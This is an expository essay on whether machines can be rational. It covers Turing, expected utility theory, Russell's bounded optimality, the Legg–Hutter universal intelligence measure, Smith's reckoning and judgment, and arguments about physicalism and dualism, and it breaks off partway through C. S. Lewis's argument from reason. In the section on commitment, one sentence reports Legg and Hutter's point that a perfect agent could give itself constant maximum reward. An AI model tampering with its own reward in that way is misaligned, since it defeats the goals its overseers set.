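# Is artificial rationality possible? The argument from physical processes, the analogy with flight, and non-human intelligence

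## What the question asks

Artificial rationality is the ability of a machine to reason, which means forming beliefs that fit its evidence and choosing actions that serve its goals. Philosophers have long asked whether a machine can have this ability, and engineers have asked too since the middle of the twentieth century. The main argument that it can is that physical processes produce human intelligence and people can approximate physical processes, so people can build intelligence. Philosophers have attacked every step of this argument, and those who accept its conclusion disagree about whether such a machine would reason as people do or differently.

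Capable machines have not yet settled the question. In early 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) published a comment in the journal *Nature*. Erika Johnson of the same university reported their conclusion that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagreed in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence). Both sides considered much the same record of high test scores, fluency across many subjects and some correct solutions to open problems in mathematics. Chen and his colleagues think we ask no more than this of a person before granting them general intelligence. Their critics call it statistical approximation and hold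 to an older meaning of the term, which requires a system to cope reliably with unfamiliar situations.

Part of this dispute is about facts, such as how badly a model's answers degrade when a medical test changes slightly. Better models could settle that part, but the rest is harder to resolve. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists to functionalism, the theory that something is a thought because of the role it plays, regardless of what kind of system it occurs in. A functionalist and an opponent can watch the same machine solve the same problem and disagree about whether it thought, and seeing it solve another won't change either's mind. Contracts now depend on such definitions. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*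 describes an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that requires a panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

### Possibility, construction and likeness

People who argue about rational machines often treat three claims as one. The first, possibility, is that nothing in logic or the laws of nature rules out such a machine. The second, construction, is that people can build one with the knowledge, materials and time they can actually get. The third, likeness, is that the machine would think as people do.

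The shortest argument that intelligent machines are possible starts from human beings. The University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI*, a set of lecture notes, argues that if materialism is true, and people consist of nothing but matter, then people are intelligent machines built out of molecules. Such machines are therefore possible "even if we lack the technology" to make them. A biologist could accept this argument and still, without contradiction, deny that anyone will build such a machine, because she thinks human intelligence took an evolutionary history so long and so lucky that nobody will ever repeat it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lists this objection among the ways of resisting the case for artificial intelligence, though he doesn't find it persuasive.

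A person can also accept that people can build intelligence but deny that it has to resemble human intelligence, as Chen and his co-authors do. They think people have already built general intelligence. According to Johnson, they also think the human brain is only one form that general intelligence can take. Bergen adds that language models learned about the world through processes unlike human learning.

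Keeping the claims separate matters most when someone treats evidence for one as evidence for another. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* bases its case on the body, emotion and social life, which shape human thinking from infancy and which language models lack. That is a good reason to doubt that these models think as humans do. It counts against the possibility of building a machine that reasons only if nothing can reason without a body, emotion and social life, which needs a separate argument. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, is more careful. He writes that some of what these systems do appears intelligent, and asks what the nature of that intelligence is if it isn't human.

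### The terms

Intelligence here means the capacity to solve problems and reach goals across many situations. It comes in degrees, and people usually judge it by what a system does. It may or may not be a single quantity. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to a general factor, *g*. Chalmers points out that correlations found among people need not hold in other kinds of system. Where necessary, he therefore talks about particular capacities, such as programming skill, and leaves open how strongly they correlate. This seems wise for machines, which can be far better than people at one task and worse than them at a similar one.

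Rationality is narrower than intelligence. Theoretical rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Practical rationality is choosing actions that serve one's goals, given those beliefs. A brilliant physicist who won't give up a refuted theory is intelligent but theoretically irrational on that subject. A man who wants above all to live long, but smokes even though he believes it will kill him, is practically irrational, though his belief fits the evidence. A beginner at chess who correctly weighs the few moves he can see is rational enough, even if he loses. Probability theory and decision theory give exact versions of both standards.

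A simulation is a computed model of a process, at any level of detail. A weather forecast, for example, comes from a simulation of the atmosphere. Chalmers, following the usage of Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, reserves "emulation" for a simulation of a system's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A program that beats a grandmaster is not necessarily emulating him, because its internal processes may be nothing like his. Chalmers's own argument for artificial intelligence relies on emulating the brain, but a machine could in principle be rational without emulating anyone.

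That last possibility depends on multiple realisability, the claim that different materials or mechanisms can carry out the same mental capacity. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early argument of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Charles Babbage had planned his Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century general computer, entirely out of mechanical parts, with wheels and cards for its memory. Given enough storage and time, it could have done what any electronic computer does. Turing concluded that electricity cannot be what matters, although people were impressed that computers and nervous systems both use it. He advised looking instead for "mathematical analogies of function". His argument is about computers, and the further claim that it also applies to minds is disputed.

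Three kinds of machine recur in these debates. A Turing machine is an idealised calculator that Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can do whatever any other Turing machine does if that machine's table is written on their tape. An ordinary computer is in effect a universal machine with a finite tape.

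A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps, over many examples, until the network's output improves. Most neural networks run as programs on digital computers, so a Turing machine could do anything they do, given enough time.

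A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. It takes in text and produces a likely continuation piece by piece. The continuation may be an essay, a proof or a working program.

### From Hobbes to Dartmouth

The idea that reasoning might be mechanical is older than any machine that could test it. Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition) by arguing that human art can imitate nature so far as to "make an artificial animal", since life is only a kind of motion. In the fifth chapter, he defined reason as "nothing but" reckoning, by which he meant adding and subtracting the consequences of names. In his account, this applies to all reasoning. Logicians add up syllogisms to make a demonstration, writers on politics add up agreements to find people's duties, and lawyers add laws to facts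 to find who is in the right. If reasoning is only this, then anything that can do the sums can reason. Nearly three centuries later, Turing used his machine to give an exact and general account of what doing the sums involves.

In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued that people are machines and that thought is the product of the brain alone. But he doubted that anyone could write down the design, because man is "so complicated a machine" that nobody can define it or form a clear idea of it in advance. He held that only experience, gained by patiently studying the body's organs, gives probable knowledge of it.

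In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, modeled a nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough of its inputs fire. They showed that networks of such switches can carry out operations of logic. Real neurons are much more complicated, but the model gave a definite sense in which a brain could compute.

Turing's 1950 paper opens with the question of whether machines can think, but within a paragraph he replaces it with a game, because answering it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. The imitation game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks questions, reads typewritten answers, and finally says which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly.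 B tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes A's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing gives B's part to a man. The best-known version ignores sex altogether: a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

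In Turing's test, the answers are typed so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or looks, and the questions can be about anything. In his example exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

Turing separated possibility, construction and likeness more clearly than many later writers. On possibility, he asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well" at the imitation game. On construction, he predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. On likeness, he conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from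 what a man does". He called this a very strong objection, but replied only that we need not worry about it if a machine does play well. Failure in the game would therefore prove little, but success would count in a machine's favour, a claim that critics have since attacked.

Turing's forecast came true about twenty-five years late. Johnson reports a test from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Chen and his co-authors found that this prediction has proved less accurate.

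The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. It also speculated, in terms similar to Hobbes's, that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. It judged the main obstacle to be "our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of the machines' capacity, rather than the capacity itself.

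La Mettrie's doubt applies to this conjecture with some force, and later developments suggest that "precisely described" can mean two things. The weights of a trained language model are a precise description in the sense that a computer can run it, but a person cannot read them and understand how the model does what it does. Bergen says that the people who build these systems lack this understanding too: "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing had allowed for this case, since he wanted to admit machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Engineers have made much progress with descriptions that run but do not explain, which is one reason why success at construction has left likeness so unclear.

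### Intelligence apart from consciousness

Many people's first objection to a thinking machine is that it would feel nothing. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture, which Turing quotes, that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it has written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that anything thinks is to be that thing, so none of us could be sure that other people think. In practice we accept that they do, and examiners use oral questioning to find out whether a student has understood something or learnt it parrot fashion. Turing didn't claim to have explained consciousness, but he thought we could ask whether machines can do what thinkers do without explaining it first.

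Intelligence, unlike experience, is an ability. According to the University of Liverpool notes, a being might solve a wide range of problems quickly and well with no inner life. The notes warn students against arguing that artificial intelligence is impossible because a machine wouldn't be conscious, unless they can first show that intelligence requires consciousness. In the notes' assessment, no one has yet made a compelling case that it does.

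Chalmers stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence is measured "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions". Behaviour here means a system's physical outputs, and dispositions are the outputs it would produce in circumstances that may never arise. He chooses this measure because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

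A stipulation of this kind fixes how a word is used and proves nothing about minds. It leaves out consciousness, understanding and intentionality, which is the way a thought is about something, as a belief can be about Paris. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even an emulation of the human brain might lack these. Chalmers thinks they are mistaken, but the stipulation lets him leave that dispute for later. As a result, words like "belief" and "goal" mean less when applied to machines. Saying that a machine believes it will rain describes only what it asserts, predicts and does, and readers who think real belief takes more than this will feel that the subject has changed.

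A behavioural measure of rationality also leaves out how a system arrives at its outputs, though this omission matters less than critics sometimes suppose. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that quite different processes can produce similar behaviour, and cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same classification, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models tended to classify confidently anyway. This difference is important for theoretical rationality, but it is a difference in behaviour. The researchers found it by looking at more of the output than the final label, and a measure that covers dispositions would register it. Such a measure would miss a system that responded correctly in every possible case but still worked in the wrong way,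 like the imaginary computer in the University of Liverpool notes that stores every possible conversation and looks up each reply.

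## Standards of rationality that do not mention humans

Turing judged a machine by comparing it with a person. A definition of rationality that covered people, firms, insects and programs alike would be useful. In their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish definitions of their field that measure a system against human performance from those that measure it against an ideal, and they choose the ideal. Their rational agent is anything that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. If a definition like this works, we can call a machine rational without first settling whether it thinks as we do.

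### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an exact meaning to "best expected outcome" in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered an agent choosing among options, some of which are lotteries, in which chance decides the outcome. For example, a farmer might have to choose between harvesting a middling crop today and waiting a week, which would give her a full crop if the weather is dry and no crop if it rains.

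Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are conditions on her preferences. Completeness means that, given any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers a full crop to a middling one and a middling one to none, she also prefers a full crop to none. Continuity means that some lottery between a full crop and no crop is exactly as good to her as a middling crop. Independence means that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss will decide whether she gets her choice or some third thing, as long as the third thing is the same in both cases.

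They proved that an agent who meets all these conditions chooses as if she had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always picked the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. We can set the farmer's utility for no crop at 0 and for a full crop at 100. If she finds a middling crop exactly as good as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of a full crop and a 40 per cent chance of none, then the middling crop has a utility of 60. Suppose the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of dry weather. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, which is more than 60, so she should wait. If the chance were 55 per cent, waiting would be worth 55 and she should harvest today.

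Utility differs from money. If a full crop sells for $10,000 and a middling one for $5,000, then waiting for a 55 per cent chance of a full crop would earn her $5,500 on average. She should still harvest today, because she values safety more than the extra $500. The forecast supplied her probabilities, but an agent usually has to form its own. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, therefore describes the ideal as maximising expected utility with both a complete, consistent preference order and a probability measure, a description that does not mention people.

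The usual argument that an agent's preferences should be transitive is a money pump. Suppose a collector prefers a seascape to a portrait, the portrait to a still life, and the still life to the seascape, and would pay $1 each time to swap for the one he prefers. He owns the still life. A dealer offers him the portrait for the still life and $1, and he accepts. She then offers him the seascape for the portrait and $1, and after that the still life for the seascape and $1. He accepts both offers, and now owns the painting he started with and is $3 poorer.

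A collector who sees all three offers coming can do better. He knows he would accept the last one, so taking the seascape would mean ending with the still life and paying $3 in all. If refusing the seascape ends the trading, he would rather buy the portrait for $1 and stop there. Foresight saves him $2, but his preferences are still a defective guide to choice. Whichever painting he owns, he prefers another, so none is best by his own standards. The money pump also doesn't show that rational preferences must be complete. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine may simply refuse to swap either for the other, and then no dealer can make money from her.

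### Why no real agent meets the ideal

The farmer had only two options and three possible outcomes. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) sets out what the classical theory requires in harder cases. The agent must be able to specify every possible outcome exactly, with no unanticipated consequences. It must also assign each outcome a definite payoff, rank all the outcomes consistently and, to calculate expected utility, know their probabilities. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or can, perform these computations in complex situations. He allowed that the unconscious might be better at deciding than the conscious mind, but thought it reasonable to look for a different decision process.

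Simon suggested dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then searching for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. He later called this satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. This threshold counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, even though a rational seller prefers $25,000. Simon's answer was that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. A threshold then makes sense, though how to set it rationally is a further question.

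This can save a lot of calculation in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal continuations. A player who looks for clearly won positions, and then checks whether the opponent can prevent them, needs to examine far fewer. In the two middle-game positions Simon tried, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Simon also counted the speed at which an animal can calculate among the constraints on its choice, along with physical limits such as its top speed. He didn't claim that the shortcuts people use are the best possible for creatures with their limits, and a further definition is needed to say what would be best.

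### The best program for a finite machine

Russell gave a standard of rationality that does not mention humans in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), where he distinguished four notions of rationality. One example is a computer that sorts rubbish at a recycling plant. Items pass under its camera on a belt, one per second, and it directs each into a bin.

With perfect rationality, the sorter would always make the best decision that the camera's picture allowed, in time to act on it. Real computers cannot do this in general, because calculation takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that the sorter would eventually reach that decision, even if the item had long since gone past. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game has this kind of rationality, but judging by Simon's estimate, it would take far too long to choose a move.

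A sorter with metalevel rationality would spend its calculating time as well as possible, perhaps glancing at a bottle but taking longer over a crushed carton. The difficulty is that deciding how long to look is also a calculation. It takes time, and deciding how much time to give it takes more. Russell escaped this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. A machine has bounded optimality if it runs the program that does best among all those it could run. In slightly simplified notation, the best program p* is

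p* = argmax V(p, M, E, U), over all programs p that can run on M

Here M is the machine, E is the class of environments it will work in, and U is the measure of success. V is the expected score from running program p on M in those environments, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explained that he wanted a definition certain to have a solution. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected score.

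Suppose the sorter can run either of two programs. The quick one takes half a second per item and is right 90 per cent of the time. The exact one takes two seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time, but while it works on one item the next goes past unsorted. Each correctly sorted item scores a point. Given 200 items, the quick program sorts them all and scores 180. The exact program sorts only 100 and scores 99, although each of its decisions is more reliable.

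The result depends on M, E and U. If the computer were four times as fast, or the belt ran at half the speed, the exact program could sort every item and would win by 198 to 180. If the penalty for each wrongly sorted item were 10 points, because a battery among the paper can start a fire, the quick program would score −20 on the original machine and the exact one 89.

This sensitivity is a problem for engineers, who don't want to redesign their programs whenever they buy a faster computer. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore also proposed a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as any other program does on the original machine. They also showed how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines. In general, though,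 knowing that a best program exists doesn't help much in finding it, because there are too many possible programs to check them all. There are about 10^301 strings of a thousand bits, and useful programs are much longer.

### A score over every environment

Bounded optimality lets us compare programs on one machine, for one class of tasks. It provides no scale for comparing a chess computer with a rat. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single measure for any system whatever, and based it on an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

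Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The rewards define the agent's goals, so chess is an environment that rewards winning.

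K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment's description on a chosen universal Turing machine. Legg and Hutter call this machine the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

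There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

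An example with only two environments shows how the weights work. Suppose the first has a complexity of 3 bits, and so a weight of 1/8, and the second has a complexity of 5 bits, and so a weight of 1/32. Agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, for a score of about 0.116. Agent Y earns 0.2 and 1.0, for a score of about 0.056. Y counts as less intelligent even though it does perfectly in the more complex environment. For a similar reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They argue that a simple program would outscore Deep Blue by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations, since it could learn a little in almost any environment.

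Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is no general method for computing K. Finding a program that produces a description shows only that K is no greater than that program's length. To show that the program is the shortest, we would have to run all the shorter ones and see whether any of them produced the description too. Some would run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which, so we may be unable to rule out that a program still running will eventually print the description.

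Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is also clear although no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence meets it. One can still estimate an agent's score by testing it on a sample of environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a prototype test that does this. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and plans for the greatest expected reward. AIXI isn't computable either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but the straightforward versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

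Legg and Hutter leave limits on time and memory out of their definition, whereas Russell makes them central. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. That seems right about how we use the word, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which program to install in the rubbish sorter.

### The choice of reference machine

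The more serious objection is that the measure depends on the reference machine. A different universal machine might need 5 bits for the first of the two environments above and 3 for the second. X's score would fall to about 0.041 and Y's would rise to about 0.131. Y would then rank as more intelligent than X, although neither agent had changed.

Any universal machine can imitate any other if given a suitable program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. For many purposes this makes the choice of machine unimportant, but here K is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple reference machines, but they had no elegant way of choosing one.

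Hutter later helped to show that the problem was worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) started with any computable policy, such as always turning left. They constructed weights that strongly favoured an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it departs from the policy. An AIXI with these weights turns left for as long as it expects a tolerable reward. Because it never turns right, it never discovers that the punishment doesn't exist. By changing the weights used to score agents, Leike and Hutter could bring AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum and any computable policy's score as close as they liked to the maximum. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

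These reference machines may be contrived, but there is no agreed definition of a "natural" one to use instead. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), if some class of machines is especially good for learning from evidence, it must exclude machines that allow arbitrary weights. This would narrow the choice but not settle it. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but say that it may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects any use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. The measure still makes no reference to human beings, but people have to choose the reference machine, and in doing so they decide which problems count most.

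### Coherence and worthwhile goals

An agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have pointless or terrible goals. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He is rational by the formal standard if he ranks his options consistently and plans his counting well, but many people would say he lacks something that reason should provide.

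Defenders of the formal standard can answer that it was never meant to assess ultimate goals. Russell and Norvig quote Aristotle's remark that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means", as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. David Hume went further and held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Judging means separately from goals is also useful in practice. We need to be able to say that a poisoner chose his means well, because that makes him dangerous, and we can condemn his goal without calling it irrational.

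This answer overlooks that even a test of coherence relies on some view of what is worth wanting. Suppose the collector who lost $3 says that he enjoys swapping paintings, and that a still life he has just won back is better than one that has hung on his wall for years. His preferences are then no longer circular, because having just won the painting back is, to him, a different outcome from having owned it all along. With fine enough distinctions between outcomes, we could make almost any series of choices look consistent. To call him incoherent, we have to assume that the swapping itself gave him nothing he could reasonably care about. Researchers make similar assumptions when they measure how consistently language models choose. These assumptions are usually harmless and fall far short of a theory of the good life, but they don't follow from the axioms.

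### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a different objection in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment, and argued that reckoning, however powerful, does not amount to judgment. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the same subject, Smith describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and he counts both older AI programs and deep learning as reckoning. (He means something broader than Russell's calculative rationality.) Smith's university, Toronto, summarises judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

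His argument draws on his idea of how thoughts represent the world, which Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) explains. In Smith's view, representation happens in a "middle distance", between direct causal contact with a thing and having nothing to do with it. A thermostat is in direct contact with the warmth of a room. A doctor thinking about a patient who has gone home is not in contact with him, and has to work to keep her thoughts true to him. If his record lists a condition that he could not possibly have, she should stop calculating the best treatment from it and ask whether the record is his, or whether its categories fit his illness at all. For Smith, this requires her to care about the patient himself and to judge her description of him by how he really is. An expected-utility calculation starts with a list of possible outcomes, and doing it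 perfectly does not show that the list was good.

Legg and Hutter had already answered Searle's similar objection that a system might perform well without understanding anything. They replied that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, their measure captures it, and if it never does, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. The same reply answers part of Smith's objection. Doctors who question suspicious records will treat more patients successfully than doctors who don't, so an agent that does the same will score higher on a measure that covers enough situations, whatever its reason.

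The reply works less well for commitment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent's only goal is reward, and they admit that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards "could simply give itself constant maximum reward", which they compare to a person taking drugs. Smith's doctor wouldn't count a falsified record of recovery as a success, because she wants the patient to be well. One could design an agent whose utility depends on the patient's health instead of on a reward signal, and it would have a reason to distrust a falsified record. No measure of performance could settle whether that would amount to the ethical commitment Smith had in mind or would only be better reckoning. His objection is therefore compatible with machines that form accurate beliefs and choose effective actions, which is all that rationality requires in the sense used here, unless those abilities turn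 out to depend on commitment too.

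## How a physical process can reason

The argument that people can build intelligence starts from the premise that physical processes carry out human reasoning and that nothing else is needed. Philosophers call this physical realisation. Biology gives the premise a good deal of support. Chalmers points out that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, made of parts that behave and interact according to laws, and he sees the brain as no exception. But other organs don't reason, and some philosophers think no arrangement of parts that follow laws could.

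### The argument from causal closure

Suppose a woman works out that her train leaves in five minutes and starts to run. Her reasoning moved her legs, which are physical. People who conclude from this that her reasoning must be physical too usually argue as follows.

1. Reasoning has physical effects, such as running for a train or writing down a proof.
2. Every physical effect has physical causes that are enough to produce it or, where chance plays a part, to fix its probability.
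3. The effects of reasoning do not regularly have two independent sets of causes, each of which would have been enough alone.
4. Therefore physical processes carry out reasoning.

Step 2 is the principle of causal closure. In *The Argument from Reason*, Victor Reppert (1998) attributes a stronger version to the materialists he opposes, that nothing non-physical can cause anything physical. That version would make step 3 unnecessary, but the weaker one is easier to defend. A physiologist can trace the movement of a leg to nerve impulses, and the impulses to charged atoms crossing the membranes of nerve cells. This suggests that physical causes are enough, but it doesn't show that there are no others. Step 3 deals with the possibility that the movement of the woman's legs had two complete sets of causes, as a man's death might if two marksmen shot him at the same instant. That could happen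 once, but it would be an odd coincidence if it happened every time anyone acted on a thought.

Some philosophers reject step 1 for conscious experience, holding that feelings are by-products of the brain with no effects. Step 1 is harder to reject for reasoning, because if reasoning had no physical effects, an author's reasoning could not influence the words they wrote, even in a book defending that view.

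The effects of brain damage on reasoning also support the premise. In 1999 the psychologists James Waltz, Keith Holyoak and their colleagues tested patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. The patients could solve problems that involved considering one relation at a time, but they did very badly when they had to combine two, for example to put people in order of height. Patients with damage to the temporal lobe combined relations normally but did worse on tests of memory and knowledge.

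Drugs can change practical reasoning. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, and often stop when their doctors reduce the dose. Brain stimulation can also change practical reasoning, within minutes. In 2006 Daria Knoch, Ernst Fehr and their colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex in volunteers who were playing a bargaining game. One player proposed how to divide some money, and the other could accept the offer or reject it, which left both with nothing. Volunteers with disruption on the right side accepted unfair offers more often, although they still judged them unfair.

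### The dualist's reply and its price

A dualist, who thinks that the mind is not physical, can accept all of these findings. In the version that René Descartes defended in the seventeenth century, the mind is a separate substance that receives information from the brain and acts on the brain in return. On this view, brain damage would impair thinking in the way that damage to a piano spoils the music, even though the pianist is separate from the piano.

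This comparison suits blindness and paralysis better than it suits Waltz's patients. They took in the problems and could give answers, but they had lost the ability to combine relations, which is part of reasoning itself. A dualist can say that the mind needs the brain for that too, but each such concession leaves less of the reasoning for the mind to do.

A better reply is to deny causal closure. Physicists have mostly tested their laws on things without minds. Conservation of energy, which people often cite against dualism, applies to systems that nothing outside acts on, and a brain is not such a system if minds act on it. Nobody has followed every particle in a thinking brain to check whether closure holds there. Closure is therefore a generalisation from the success of physical explanation elsewhere, including in single nerve cells, so a dualist can reject it without contradicting any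 experiment.

If a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, then some charged atoms in the brain move in ways that the known forces don't explain. Physicists would have to add a new influence to their equations, one that operates in brains and apparently nowhere else. They would also have to find out where its energy comes from, or accept that energy is not conserved there.

Some dualists hope to avoid this through quantum mechanics, which gives only the probabilities of individual events, so a mind might settle the outcomes without adding energy. Suppose a thousand nerve cells each have an independent 50 per cent chance of releasing their chemical signal at a given moment, and a mind needs most of them to release it together to raise an arm. If the cells follow the quantum probabilities, they agree no more often than a thousand tossed coins, and the mind has no control. To gain control, it would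 have to create a correlation between the cells that quantum mechanics doesn't predict. An experimenter could in principle look for such a correlation, or for the unexplained push, but nobody has found either.

Chalmers is well known for arguing that physical facts do not explain consciousness, and he has sympathy for some forms of dualism about it. But he doesn't think there is much evidence for the strong Cartesian form that this objection depends on, in which something non-physical substantially affects the brain and behaviour. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that its role would be impossible to emulate. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

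Dualism alone wouldn't rule out artificial reasoning either. Chalmers notes that people might be able to emulate or create non-physical processes, though this isn't obvious. Turing made a similar point in 1950, when he told theologians that if God gives souls to the children that parents produce, He could also give one to a machine. Some famous critics of artificial intelligence don't object to the idea that a physical system could reason. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, and Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that no algorithm can match the brain, but according to Chalmers both allow that it may be some other kind of mechanism.

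### The argument from reason

Another objection says nothing about what minds consist of. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, asked in *Miracles* (1947) what would become of reasoning if nature were all there is. He called the view that it is "naturalism", and took it to mean that every event, including every thought, is the product of natural causes. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compares the two editions of the book. The argument in the 1947 edition was roughly this:

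1. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought.
2. If irrational causes fully explain a thought, it is not valid.
3. Therefore, if naturalism is true, no thought is valid, including the thought that naturalism is true.

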